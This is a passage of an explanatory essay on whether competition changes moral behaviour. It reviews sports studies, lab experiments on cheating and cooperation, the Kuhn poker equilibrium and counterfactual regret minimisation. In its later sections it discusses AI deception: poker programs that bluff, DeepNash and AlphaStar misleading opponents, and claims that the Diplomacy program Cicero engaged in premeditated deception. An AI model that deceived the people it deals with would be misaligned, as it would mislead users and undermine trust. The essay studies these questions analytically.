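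Their breakdown by study design is the most relevant to the question of cause. In the 40 samples that researchers surveyed only once, the correlation was −0.007. In the eight longitudinal samples it was 0.074, significantly above zero. In the imaginary group of teenagers, the longitudinal figure would mean that about 54% of the athletes had broken the law, against 46% of the others. Spruit and colleagues call all such differences extremely small and doubt that they matter in practice, though most parents would want to know about a difference this large. A better reason for caution is that the analysis combined results that adjusted for teenagers' backgrounds with results that did not. Following people over time helps to show cause only if the analysis also accounts for how they behaved at the start.

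Later studies have not confirmed a general harm. *Sports participation and psychosocial health* followed 487 children and found that neither belonging to a sports club nor playing a contact sport was significantly associated with externalising problems, such as aggression and rule-breaking. HealthDay's *Want to avoid having a troublesome teen* (2025) reports a study in which boys who consistently took part in organised sport between the ages of 6 and 10 were less defiant a few years later, but girls showed no such benefit.

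*Does physical activity affect social skills and antisocial behavior?* used a stronger method on 1,510 boys and 1,696 girls in China, comparing each child with the same child at another time to remove the influence of any trait that stays constant. The link between activity and antisocial behaviour varied with the child's sex and whether the child had siblings. But the activities included cycling and roller skating, so the results concern exercise as much as competition.

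Some programmes use sport to keep young people out of trouble. The College of Policing's *Sports programmes designed to prevent crime and reduce reoffending* summarises a review of 24 studies, half of them about people who had already offended, and concludes that such programmes can reduce crime. This doesn't contradict Spruit and colleagues, who excluded such programmes. A programme may also offer mentors, counselling or a route into work, so *The effects of sports and physical activity interventions* (Malhotra, Mohan and colleagues, 2021) lists "sports plus" programmes separately from sport. Mentoring may do more than the sport itself to keep an offender out of prison.

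### Cricket teams of mixed caste

Two field experiments on sport assigned people at random. *Types of Contact* (Lowe, 2021) reports one of them, a set of cricket leagues in India.

Lowe randomly assigned men from different castes either to play in cricket leagues or to a control group that did not play. Within the leagues, Lowe also randomized whether a man's teammates came from his own caste or from several, and which teams he played against.

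Men who shared a team with men of other castes made more friends across caste lines, showed less favouritism towards their own caste, and traded more efficiently with men of other castes. Playing against other castes generally reduced both cross-caste interaction and efficiency in trade.

The trade result is direct evidence of how competition affects conduct in general-sum games, since both people can profit from a swap. Men who had played cricket against other castes lost some of these gains. The effect carried over to trade, which had nothing to do with cricket, and random assignment makes selection an unlikely explanation.

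This is a narrow kind of carry-over, though. All the men played competitive cricket, whether their opponents came from other castes or their own. If competing made men in both groups a little more selfish, comparing the groups would not show it. The comparison isolates the effect of playing against a particular group, and a man could become warier of that group without becoming more ruthless in general.

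### Christian and Muslim footballers in Iraq

Mousa's *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* tested more directly how far a change in conduct spreads. Mousa recruited 42 teams of Christian amateur footballers for two-month leagues. The Islamic State had driven the players from their homes, and many believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. She added three players to each team, choosing at random whether they would be Muslims, who had also fled the Islamic State, or fellow Christians. The Muslim and Christian newcomers were about equally skilled, and league guidelines gave them similar playing time.

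Mousa then measured how the original Christian players behaved in football and elsewhere. The table shows the difference between players with Muslim teammates and those without.

| What the player did | Setting | Effect of Muslim teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Said he would not mind joining a mixed team next season | Football | +13 percentage points |
| Voted for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize | Football | +26 percentage points |
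| Trained with Muslims at least once a week, six months later | Football | +49 percentage points |
| Came to a mixed dinner and dance | Elsewhere | None detected |
| Used an $8 restaurant voucher in mostly Muslim Mosul | Elsewhere | None detected |
| Gave his $1 survey fee to a neutral charity instead of a Christian one | Elsewhere | None detected |

The change lasted for months and extended to Muslims on other teams, but Mousa could not detect it outside football. Players did not become more comfortable with Muslim neighbours or less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for Christian suffering. They did agree more with general statements about national unity, such as that dividing Iraq into religious groups is arbitrary, so opinions about Iraq were apparently easier to change than social behaviour such as having dinner with strangers.

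The outcomes outside football were also more demanding. Voting for an opponent was easy, while the restaurant was a 40-minute drive away in a city that the players had reason to fear. A small improvement in attitudes might be enough to change a vote but not to get a player to make that drive. This difference in difficulty can be only part of the explanation, because donating the survey fee to a neutral charity cost the player no more than donating it to a church.

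Mousa's results on opponents differ from Lowe's. Christians on all-Christian teams played against mixed teams without becoming more prejudiced over the season, and those matches produced no more yellow and red cards than other matches. She did not randomly assign whether these players faced Muslims, so her evidence on the effect of playing against another group is weaker than Lowe's.

Lowe found effects in trade, while Mousa found none at dinner or in restaurants, and the difference in setting may explain this. Mousa suggests that the trauma of war makes it harder for goodwill to extend from people one knows to a whole group. Friendship is also close to the game if the new friends are men from the same league. It is then more like Mousa's players training together six months later than like visiting a stranger's restaurant.

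### Coaches, teammates and the type of sport

In its account of why sport might affect crime, CrimeSolutions notes that players may copy the people around them. On this view, a team's effect depends on what its coach praises and what its players boast about, and competition itself may matter little.

Spruit and colleagues found that delinquency had a correlation of −0.047 with school sport and 0.042 with sport outside school. Neither figure differed significantly from zero, but they differed significantly from each other. Coaching may explain the difference, since schools often have skilled coaches who talk to teachers, while outside clubs often rely on volunteers. Fullinwider cites an estimate that nine in ten of America's 2.5 million volunteer coaches have no formal preparation. But a school can also drop a badly behaved pupil from the team, which would make school athletes look better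 regardless of the coaching.

Kavussanu and Ntoumanis found that athletes who felt successful when they improved or mastered a skill were a little less likely to report lying to officials or breaking rules, with correlations of −0.18 and −0.19. They also cite research showing that basketball coaches emphasize results more as players move from elementary to high school. Coaches who praise improvement might therefore reduce cheating, but the evidence is correlational, and athletes who care about improvement may seek out such coaches.

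A team can teach habits, such as drinking, that don't come from competing. According to *Sports-team participation and risk behaviors among US high school students*, involvement in sport can be associated with more alcohol use but with less, or more variable, use of marijuana and other drugs. If competition made teenagers generally reckless, we would expect alcohol and drug use to rise together. Differences in what teammates admire and coaches punish would explain the pattern better, although the surveys did not measure either.

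The type of sport matters less consistently than the studies of wrestlers and football players suggest. Spruit and colleagues found no significant difference between contact and non-contact sports. Individual sports had a small positive correlation with delinquency (0.057), while team sports had none. (The article's discussion reverses the result for individual sports, but its table and results section both report it as given here.) These correlations fit poorly with the idea that team loyalty makes athletes behave badly elsewhere, though only five samples covered individual sports.

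Age may explain some of the disagreement. The boys who became less defiant were playing organised sport between the ages of 6 and 10, when many American leagues still let everyone play. The Bergen boys were entering adolescence, and Spruit and colleagues studied teenagers. A seven-year-old in a Saturday league may be learning quite different things from a sixteen-year-old competing for a place on a selective team.

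Winning might matter too. In an exploratory analysis, Mousa found that the effects were strongest among teams that reached the final, and that players on successful mixed teams did become more tolerant of Muslim strangers, though success alone had little effect. Success was not randomly assigned, so the winning teams may have been the ones that already got on well.

### What the experiments leave open

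Mousa's experiment can show the effect of having Muslim teammates but not the effect of playing football, because every group played. She did set up a comparison league with no Muslim players, but its players competed too, and she did not assign teams to it at random.

Lowe compared men who played in the leagues with a control group who did not. League participation reduced the differences between castes overall, which suggests that the benefits of sharing a team outweighed the harm of facing other castes as opponents. But men in the leagues also got exercise, company and mixed teammates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of competition. It also concerned relations between castes, and neither experiment tested whether players became more willing to lie, cheat or hurt people in general.

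The causal evidence therefore supports only the claim that playing with or against members of a group can change how people treat that group, sometimes outside the sport. The Bergen study gives some reason to suspect that power sports make certain boys behave worse, but it can't separate the effect of competing from the effect of the people around them in the sport. No study here shows that competition itself makes athletes more deceitful or selfish in everyday life, and none is good enough to rule this out.

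## Does a contest change how people behave afterwards?

A laboratory contest can isolate the effect of competing, which the field experiments on cricket and football teams could not separate from the effects of company, exercise and mixed teams. The experimenter gives everyone the same dull task and randomly assigns some people to compete at it and others to earn a fixed rate. Everyone then gets the same chance to share money or to cheat. If the people who competed behave worse, neither their temperament nor the task itself can be the reason.

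### Choices during a contest and after it

An experiment with a contest tests carry-over only if the moral choice doesn't affect who wins. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments of both kinds. In one, people solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each answer they claimed. People in the competition group earned another 70 pence if they claimed more answers than a randomly chosen rival. If people in that group lied more, they may just have wanted the 70 pence.

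In another experiment, people dragged sliders on a screen to their midpoints. In the competition group, the best of 25 players won £10. Everyone then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. Giving couldn't affect the contest, so lower donations in the competition group would be carry-over.

In a third experiment, people competed in groups of four for symbolic medals. Afterwards, each could pay one unit of money to raise or lower another player's holdings by up to 30 units. This experiment could also detect spite, because players gained nothing by paying to make someone else poorer.

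### Forty-five experiments on one question

These three experiments are part of a much larger project, in which Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs and picked 50 at random, of which 45 went ahead. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to these designs, about 400 to each, and roughly half of each group competed. The teams had registered their analyses in advance, and the organisers published every result.

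On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). With an effect of this size, if we randomly picked one person who had competed and one who hadn't, the one who hadn't would behave better about 52% of the time.

Results varied across designs more than chance would explain. Even with unlimited volunteers, the effects would have had an estimated standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If these underlying effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs in ten. In the actual results, competition made behaviour worse in seven designs and better in two, at the 5% significance level. The other 36 showed no clear effect.

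A team that ran only one of these experiments could therefore have got a precise and correct answer about its own design but learned little about competition in general. According to Huber and colleagues, 95% of such answers would fall between a harm of 0.42 standard deviations and a benefit of 0.25.

The average also doesn't estimate carry-over, because it combines two kinds of design. The moral choice could affect who won in 26 of the 45 designs, as in the puzzle contest, but not in the other 19, as in the donation experiment. This is close to the distinction between choices made during and after a contest, though Huber and colleagues did not classify the designs by timing. They found no significant difference between the two kinds, but with so few designs, the comparison could easily miss a difference as large as the average effect.

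The average estimate of harm may also be a little too high. The teams rated one another's designs before any data came in, and only the worse-rated half produced clear evidence of harm. In four designs, people who competed dropped out at a different rate from those who didn't. Excluding those four lowers the estimate to 0.066.

### Do winners cheat more?

In a widely cited set of experiments, *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior*, Schurr and Ritov reported a much larger effect, though only on winners. Students competed at estimating how many signs flashed across a screen. The experimenters secretly chose the winners at random and gave them earbuds as a prize. Each student who took part in the next task rolled two dice under a cup, looked through a hole that only they could see through, and took one shekel per spot from a packet of twelve, leaving the rest for another student.

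Honest players of this game will average seven, so a group that claims much more must include some cheats, though nobody can identify them because any one roll might really have been a twelve. Winners claimed 8.75 shekels on average, according to Scientific American's *How Winning Leads to Cheating*, while losers' claims did not differ significantly from seven. In further experiments, the effect appeared when people recalled beating others, but not when they had won a lottery or reached a personal goal.

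*Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2022) found serious problems with this evidence. The comparison group, students who rolled the dice without any contest, included only 23 people whose honesty the game could measure, and the experimenters did not randomly assign students to that group or the contest. Winners claimed more than losers, but that could be because losing made people more honest and winning had no effect.

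Colman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 259 British students, whom they randomly assigned to win, to lose or to do the estimation task without a contest. To control who won without lying, they paired each competitor with one of two accomplices, one who deliberately scored zero and one who scored perfectly. The dice now paid 25 pence per spot, so honest players would average 175 pence.

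| Group | Average claim | Average claim in dice spots |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | 213 pence | 8.5 |
| Losers | 204 pence | 8.1 |
| No contest | 203 pence | 8.1 |

All three British groups cheated, and the differences between them were not significant. The winners claimed nearly as many spots as the Israeli winners had, but this time the other two groups cheated too. The original comparison group averaged 7.13, but it had only 23 students, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 6.1 to 8.2. The original study therefore could not rule out that cheating is as common without a contest as it was among the British students.

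The replication doesn't rule out an effect of winning. On a rough calculation from the published averages, winners might have claimed anywhere from 0.4 spots fewer to 1.2 spots more than students who had not competed. That range excludes the original gap of about 1.6 spots but includes an effect as small as the average in the 45 designs.

In a second experiment, Colman and colleagues asked 275 students to toss a coin ten times at home and report the number of heads. One student in twenty would receive £5 for each head reported. On average, winners reported 5.73 heads and losers 5.68. Students who had not competed, but whose cheating would also cost a partner money, reported 5.88.

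Colman and colleagues raise the possibility that winners cheat only in the exact conditions of the original study, where the leftover money went to someone who had not played the dice game. Winners may have thought that this person had done nothing to deserve it. But Colman's team notes that few people outside a laboratory know that their victims have done nothing to earn the money.

Schurr and Ritov's suggested explanation, that winning makes people feel entitled and entitled people cheat, also lacks support. Wu, Blue and Clark (2017) point out in a commentary that Schurr and Ritov did not report the test that would link these two steps. Wu and colleagues propose a rise in testosterone after a win as an alternative, but they had no testosterone data from these students. In Colman and colleagues' coin experiment, winners did not feel significantly more entitled than the others, and entitlement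 did not predict how many heads people claimed.

Some experiments on cheating after a win don't test carry-over. In *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition*, for example, people played two contests in a row against the same opponent, so someone who cheated in the second may have been trying to win it rather than showing an effect of the first.

### Cooperation after competitive pay

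Competing could leave people honest but less willing to cooperate. Buser and Dreber (2016) tested this in *The Flipside of Comparative Payment Schemes* with 1,700 Americans recruited online, who spent two minutes positioning sliders. Some earned 4 cents per slider. Others competed in groups of four, where the winner earned 16 cents per slider and the rest earned nothing.

After the contest, everyone received 80 cents and chose how much to put into a common fund with three strangers they had not competed against. As in Engl and colleagues' experiment, contributions were doubled and shared equally among the four, so each cent returned only half a cent to the giver.

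People who had earned a fixed rate contributed 52 cents on average, while those who had competed contributed 46. Most of this gap seems to come from fewer people contributing all 80 cents, which competing made about eight percentage points less likely. The share who contributed nothing rose by a smaller and less certain amount.

But a third group, which did not compete, also contributed only 45 cents. A lottery picked one in four of them to earn 16 cents per slider, and the rest earned nothing. So the drop doesn't require a contest of skill, and may be a reaction to any scheme in which one person takes everything. The result would still matter to an employer choosing a bonus scheme, but it is weaker evidence that trying to beat someone changes how a person behaves.

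In a fourth group, people learned whether they had won before they chose their contributions. Winners gave 44 cents and losers 42, which is not a significant difference. People who knew they had won still gave less than the fixed-rate group, so pessimism about their winnings can't explain the whole effect. Buser and Dreber mention an earlier experiment, by Chen in 2010, in which losers became less likely to give ten cents to charity but winners did not. Such disagreements are unsurprising given how much results varied across the 45 designs.

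Buser and Dreber think that competitive pay brings competitive norms to mind, and that these norms keep influencing people in the next task. In a further experiment, they had people unscramble sentences containing competitive language, and contributions fell by a similar amount. This fits their explanation, but the pay and the language could have lowered contributions for different reasons. Someone who has just competed may also expect strangers to contribute less and hold back for that reason, without caring any less about them.

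### When the game itself teaches defection

Positioning sliders doesn't give people practice in treating others badly. Peysakhovich and Rand came closer to training a disposition, because their subjects learned either to cooperate or to defect in repeated prisoner's dilemmas before making one-shot choices. In the main experiment, subjects played just over 50 rounds. The group that learned to cooperate had ten partners, and the group that learned to defect had 45, because its games usually ended after one round.

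The earlier games also affected people's willingness to punish and to trust others. In a second experiment, with 122 people, subjects could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had been selfish towards a third person. Those who had learned to cooperate were more willing to do so, although they gained nothing by it. There was some evidence that those who had learned to defect were more willing to punish people who had contributed generously to a common fund. They were also less likely to say, in answer to a standard survey question, that most people can be trusted.

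Peysakhovich and Rand attribute these results to habit too. As in the main experiment, the earlier game had less influence on people who avoided the tempting wrong answers in the puzzles.

Mood probably doesn't explain the results, because the two groups reported similar moods. Expectations about partners could explain some of the results, but probably not all. In the trust game, a recipient's decision counted only if the partner had already handed over money, so recipients could assume that the partner was trusting. Even so, those who had learned to defect returned 22.1% of the money, while those who had learned to cooperate returned 33.7%. This gap is about as large as the one in the dictator game, where people knew nothing about the partner's intentions.

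The finding that people cooperate more when they decide intuitively has not replicated, which weakens the case that habit explains the effect of earlier games on later giving. But that effect doesn't depend on the finding, and could be real even if habit is the wrong explanation.

It is harder to say whether subjects had really formed a habit, because they got no feedback on the results of their choices during the one-shot games. A habit that would disappear after two or three disappointing rounds would look the same in this experiment as one that would last for years.

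### Comparing the effects

The table puts the main results on a common scale. The figures for the last three experiments are rough calculations from the published statistics.

| Experiment | Comparison | Later choice | How much worse, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Competing or not, in 45 designs | Various, including some that affected the contest | 0.09 |
| Colman and colleagues, dice | Winning or not competing | Money claimed | 0.14 (not significant) |
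| Buser and Dreber | Competing or earning a fixed rate | Money put into a common fund | 0.17 |
| Peysakhovich and Rand, online | Learning to defect or to cooperate | Money given to a stranger | Probably at least 0.4 |

The measured effect of learning to defect is much larger than the others, but it is not directly comparable with them. The other experiments compared competition with a neutral task, while Peysakhovich and Rand had no neutral group, so part of the difference they found may come from people who had become kinder.

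Even so, learning to defect might plausibly have a larger effect than competing in a slider contest really does. Peysakhovich and Rand's subjects made dozens of choices about whether to help or exploit a partner, then faced similar choices with someone new, whereas people in a slider contest practise moving sliders. A poker player's experience is more like learning to defect, because the game repeatedly rewards misleading an opponent. But poker is zero-sum, so learning to bluff differs from learning to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where defectors pass up gains that both players could have had.

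None of these experiments shows how long an effect lasts. Schurr told Scientific American that competitions have long-lasting effects, but the dice game was the students' next task after the competition. Half of Buser and Dreber's subjects finished the experiment, including the contest, within seven minutes. Huber and colleagues told their research teams to keep each experiment under fifteen minutes. By comparison, six months after the league, Mousa was still recording whether her footballers trained with Muslims.

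The stakes were small as well. Huber and colleagues capped the average bonus at £1.70, and most of the sums that people could share or steal were no more than about the price of a lunch. A contest for so little may not arouse much rivalry, so the effect could be larger when a job or a championship depends on the result. It could also be smaller, because someone who keeps an extra six cents from strangers may behave well when the strangers stand to lose something important.

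The experiments also can't show the effects of years of practice. A professional who has bluffed for a decade has had far more time to form a habit than someone who has played 50 rounds. But he has also gone home after thousands of games and dealt honestly with people who would have punished him for bluffing. If bracketed morality is right, that experience may make him better than a beginner at confining his bluffing to the game.

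## What does a poker program learn when it learns to bluff?

A poker program has learned only poker, so if the game is small enough, researchers can list everything it has learned and look for a tendency to deceive. With a professional who has bluffed for ten years, they can't easily separate the effects of bluffing from the effects of everything else the person learned in that time.

### Poker with three cards

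In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a game that he could solve completely. The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip (the ante) into the pot and take one card. The first player either passes or bets one more chip. If the first player bets, the second can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. If the first player passes, the second can also pass, in which case the higher card wins the antes, or bet, in which case the first player must fold or call.

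Nobody should call with the jack, which can't win, or fold the king, which can't lose. The first player also gains nothing by betting with the queen, since a jack will fold and a king will call. So a sensible first player bets only with a king or a jack, and a bet with the jack is a bluff.

Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king. If the chance of a jack is *p*, calling earns 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 chips on average. That equals −1, the same as folding, when *p* is 1/4.

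The first player is as likely to hold the jack as the king, so if they bet the jack one third as often as the king, one bet in four will be a bluff. An opponent with the queen then does equally well by calling or folding. If the first player bluffed more often, the opponent could profit by always calling with the queen. If the first player bluffed less often, the opponent could always fold the queen, and the king would rarely win more than the ante. As Brown and Sandholm write in their paper on the poker program Libratus, "the value of an action depends on the probability it is played."

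The second player has to leave the first player indifferent too. If the first player has the jack, passing loses one chip. Betting loses two chips against a king, and against a queen it wins one if the second player folds and loses two if the second player calls. Passing and betting are equally good if the second player calls with the queen one time in three. After a pass, the second player should also bluff with the jack one time in three.

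The table shows the first player's average result for each deal when both sides play this way. Here the first player always bets the king, bets the jack a third of the time, and, after passing with the queen, calls a bet two thirds of the time.

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result, in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −2/3 |
| Jack | King | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 |
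| Queen | King | −5/3 |
| King | Jack | +1 |
| King | Queen | +4/3 |

The results of the six deals add up to −1/3 of a chip. The deals are equally likely, so the game is worth −1/18 of a chip per hand to the first player. Kuhn thought this disadvantage probably came from having to act first.

The first player can do equally well with other strategies that keep the ratio of one to three and adjust how often the player calls with the queen to match. At one extreme, the first player opens with a pass on every card, never bluffing, and still loses only 1/18 of a chip per hand.

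### Learning from regret

Texas hold'em has far too many decision points for anyone to solve it this way. Most strong poker programs have instead used versions of *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). *Regret* here means how much more an action would have earned than the program's current strategy did.

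In the first round of training, both players choose at random. When the first player holds the jack, opening with a bet earns −0.5 chips on average, because the opponent folds half the time (+1) and calls half the time (−2). Passing earns −1.25, partly because the untrained program sometimes calls a later bet with the jack. The program's even mix of the two earns −0.875, so the regret for betting is −0.5 − (−0.875) = 0.375 and the regret for passing is −0.375.

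The algorithm then makes each action's probability proportional to its total regret so far, counting negative totals as zero. Only betting has a positive total, so in the second round the program always bets with the jack. But the opponent has also been learning and now calls every bet with a queen or king. Betting loses two chips, while passing and then folding would have lost one. This adds 1 to the regret for passing and nothing to the regret for betting. The totals are now 0.625 for passing and 0.375 for betting, so in the third round the program bluffs 37.5% of the time.

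The algorithm does the same calculation at every decision point. At later points, it weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead there, assuming the program made every choice needed to get there. The regret is called counterfactual because of this assumption.

The strategy may keep changing a lot from round to round. Neller and Lanctot (2013) stress in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that the average of the strategies from all the rounds approaches an equilibrium, not the last one. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games, if both players' average regret is below some amount, neither can gain more than twice that amount by abandoning the average strategy. In Kuhn's game, the average strategy ends up bluffing with the jack between zero and a third of the time, about a third as often as it bets the king.

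### What the finished program contains

Kuhn poker has 12 decision points, since a player can hold any of three cards in any of four betting situations. For each decision point, Neller and Lanctot's program stores a label, the total regret for each action and the sum of the probabilities it has given each action. The finished strategy is 12 probabilities of betting, one for each decision point.

None of these numbers represents honesty, or what the opponent thinks the program is trying to do. The opponent's behaviour changes them only by changing how often each action wins or loses chips. The algorithm adjusts the probability of betting with a jack the same way it adjusts the probability of betting with a king. Kuhn defined bluffing as betting with the lowest card.

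Libratus, a larger program, represents something like an opponent's beliefs about its cards. When it works out how to play the rest of a hand, it calculates how likely it would be to hold each possible pair of cards, given how it has played so far. An opponent who knew its strategy would assign the same probabilities. But Libratus has no separate category for misleading bets.

It is harder to be sure about DeepNash, which uses a neural network to play the board game Stratego. In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces and hides their ranks from the other. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) report giving DeepNash no explicit model of its opponent. But in one match it had lost more valuable pieces than its opponent and still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, apparently because its remaining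 pieces were mostly unidentified. The network had learned to treat hidden ranks as an advantage. It may have formed some internal estimate of what opponents believe, though nobody built one in.

### The matches against professionals

These programs are now dated, but their results show that bluffing learned this way works against experts. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading specialists and won by an average of 14.7 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it made aggressive "overbets" that were not then part of top-level play, so it can't have been merely copying human experts.

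Pluribus extended the approach to six players in 2019. Carnegie Mellon University reports that it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about $480 per 100 hands according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*. Brown and Sandholm estimate in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that computing its basic strategy would have cost about $144. The proof that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium no longer applies with six players, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its winning record in play.

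DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked matches on the games site Gravon in April 2022 and reached third place. In one match, it chased a strong piece with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were its strongest. The opponent tried to capture the Scout with a Spy and lost the Spy. In another match, DeepNash advanced its actual strongest piece, and an opponent who apparently suspected a bluff attacked it and lost an important piece.

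Stratego programs have since become much stronger. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated human player, Pim Niemeijer, 15 games to 1 with 4 draws. Programs can also now learn bluffing games without specialised algorithms like the ones behind Libratus. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained on a war game with hidden information and rewarded only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

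### Playing safely and exploiting mistakes

An equilibrium strategy protects a player against every possible opponent, but it doesn't exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker always folds the queen when facing a bet, but otherwise plays perfectly. A first player using the equilibrium strategy still loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, because betting the jack one-third as often as the king makes calling and folding with the queen equally good. A first player who noticed this weakness could bet every jack and every king, and would win 1/18 per hand. But if the second player then started calling every bet with the queen, the first player would lose 5/18 per hand.

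Brown and Sandholm mostly avoided that risk. Libratus used its opponents' play mainly to find gaps in its own strategy, and each night it worked out better responses to bet sizes the professionals had been using. Pluribus didn't adapt to its opponents. Ataraxos didn't either, and Niemeijer knew this and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. These programs can still profit from many mistakes, such as calling with a hand that can't win, without identifying who makes them.

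An equilibrium program bluffs gullible and suspicious opponents at the same rate, whereas a swindler looks for gullible people. Researchers are also building programs that adapt to their opponents, which makes them more like a swindler. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), for example, describes a poker program that learns to exploit weaker play.

### Is a bluffing frequency a disposition?

Bluffing is a disposition in one sense, because a program that bluffs with the jack a third of the time will keep doing so for as long as anyone runs it.

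But the program does not learn a tendency to deceive when deception is advantageous. Against an equilibrium opponent, bluffing and passing with the jack both lose one chip on average, so the bluff brings no immediate advantage. It helps only by making opponents willing to call when the program bets a king. A first player who passes on every card does just as well without bluffing. The same algorithm could have produced either program, so it would be odd to call the one that bluffs more dishonest.

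The bluffing rate also depends on the stakes. Kuhn found that if the bet is larger than the ante, the first player should never bluff. Someone could raise the bet to two chips, run the algorithm again and get a first player that no longer bluffs, without having made the program more honest. Human players also adjust to the stakes. But a person who bluffs may have become more comfortable with misleading people, which Kuhn's 12 probabilities can't represent, and that comfort could outlast a change in the rules.

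### Is bluffing deception?

Park and colleagues count bluffing as deception because it systematically produces false beliefs, as a hand of Kuhn poker shows. A player holding the queen starts out thinking her opponent is equally likely to have the jack or the king, but after the opponent bets, she puts the chance of a jack at one in four. If the opponent does have the jack, the bet has made her belief less accurate, and if she folds, she gives up the pot with the better card. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* likewise finds "elements of deceptive behavior" in the game's equilibrium strategies.

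Bluffing can be deceptive even though the rules allow it and everyone at the table has accepted them. That acceptance is a good reason to think that bluffing is fair, but people can consent to being deceived, as the audience at a magic show does. Park and colleagues also count feints in the video game StarCraft II as deception, although the rules allow those too. The program AlphaStar sent troops to one place to distract opponents from another.

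A bluff can be deceptive without being a lie. The philosopher Roy Sorensen, whom Park and colleagues quote, defines lying as "asserting what one does not believe", and a player who bets a jack asserts nothing about the card. A footballer who clutches an uninjured ankle may not say anything either, but he is certainly trying to deceive the referee. The objection that a bet asserts nothing also would not cover a program that makes promises in words, as the Diplomacy program Cicero does.

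A better objection is that bluffing in equilibrium works by keeping the opponent uncertain, and doesn't require her to be wrong about how the program plays. Over many hands, a player who knows the equilibrium strategy correctly expects one bet in four to be a bluff. The program could publish its bluffing rate and lose nothing, whereas a swindler relies on his victims not knowing his methods.

The word "deception" therefore fits a single bluff better than it fits the whole strategy. It fits the strategy better when human opponents misjudge how often the program bluffs, since their mistaken beliefs can then repeatedly cost them money. Perolat and colleagues are more cautious about DeepNash, saying they use words like "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, to describe its play as a human observer might interpret it.

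### What a poker program could take elsewhere

The algorithm can easily be adapted to other games. Sokota and colleagues used the techniques behind Ataraxos to train a program for Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the game that calls for more bluffing, and it beat three world champions. They also trained a program that set a new record in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another limited hints. Hanabi players share a score, so misleading a teammate would hurt them both. The same learning methods produced a bluffer in one game and a helpful partner in the other because the rewards were different.

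Code can also be reused in other settings. *Let's Read*, a commentary on the Pluribus paper, quotes the paper's disclosure that most of the program's code was earlier game-solving code, which two companies had exclusively licensed. If either company ran that code on an auction, it would get a strategy for auctions.

The learned strategy doesn't carry over, even to a game with the same cards. In Kuhn poker with a two-chip bet, a first player who keeps bluffing with the jack a third of the time is making a mistake.

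Brown and Sandholm note that counterfactual regret minimisation learns to avoid any action that is always worse than some other, whatever the opponents do. It would therefore learn to defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always scores worse than defecting. The same algorithm has mastered poker, but it would learn to defect without any poker training, so its defection would not be evidence that poker had made it ruthless.

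People can carry over from poker the assumption that the other side's gain must be their own loss. If a developer wrongly set up a negotiation as a zero-sum game, the resulting program would pass up deals that were good for both sides, because the developer had described the problem incorrectly.

A language model that learns Kuhn poker is a different case, because the same network chooses its bets and generates its answers to all other prompts.

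## Did the Diplomacy program Cicero learn to betray?

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, combines a language model with a program that plans moves. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players promise each other help in ordinary language and can break those promises. Meta's researchers said they had made Cicero largely honest, but Park and colleagues read the records of its games and said it had engaged in premeditated deception.

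### Promises nobody can enforce

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power just before the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are "supply centers", and a player who holds 18 supply centers wins. On each main turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its place, move, or support another unit, including another player's. Equally supported forces usually block each other, so players rarely get far alone. But all agreements between players are non-binding, according to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022).

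Most games end without an outright winner. In Cicero's games, each player then scored in proportion to the square of the number of centers they held. The seven scores add up to 100%, so the game as a whole is zero-sum, but two players can gain together at the expense of the other five.

Suppose six players hold five centers each and the seventh holds four. A player with five centers would score 15%. If two of the players with five centers formed an alliance and each captured two more, leaving the other five players with four each, both allies would score 28%. If one ally then seized three centers from the other, the traitor would score 51% and the victim 8%. So a player can gain from an alliance and then gain more by being the first to break it.

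Betrayal is also risky, because the victim may spend the rest of the game seeking revenge. In an online question session, Cicero's developers, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys the trust they have built. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* likewise reports that honesty is more common in high-level play, where reliable allies make longer plans possible.

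### Why self-play was not enough

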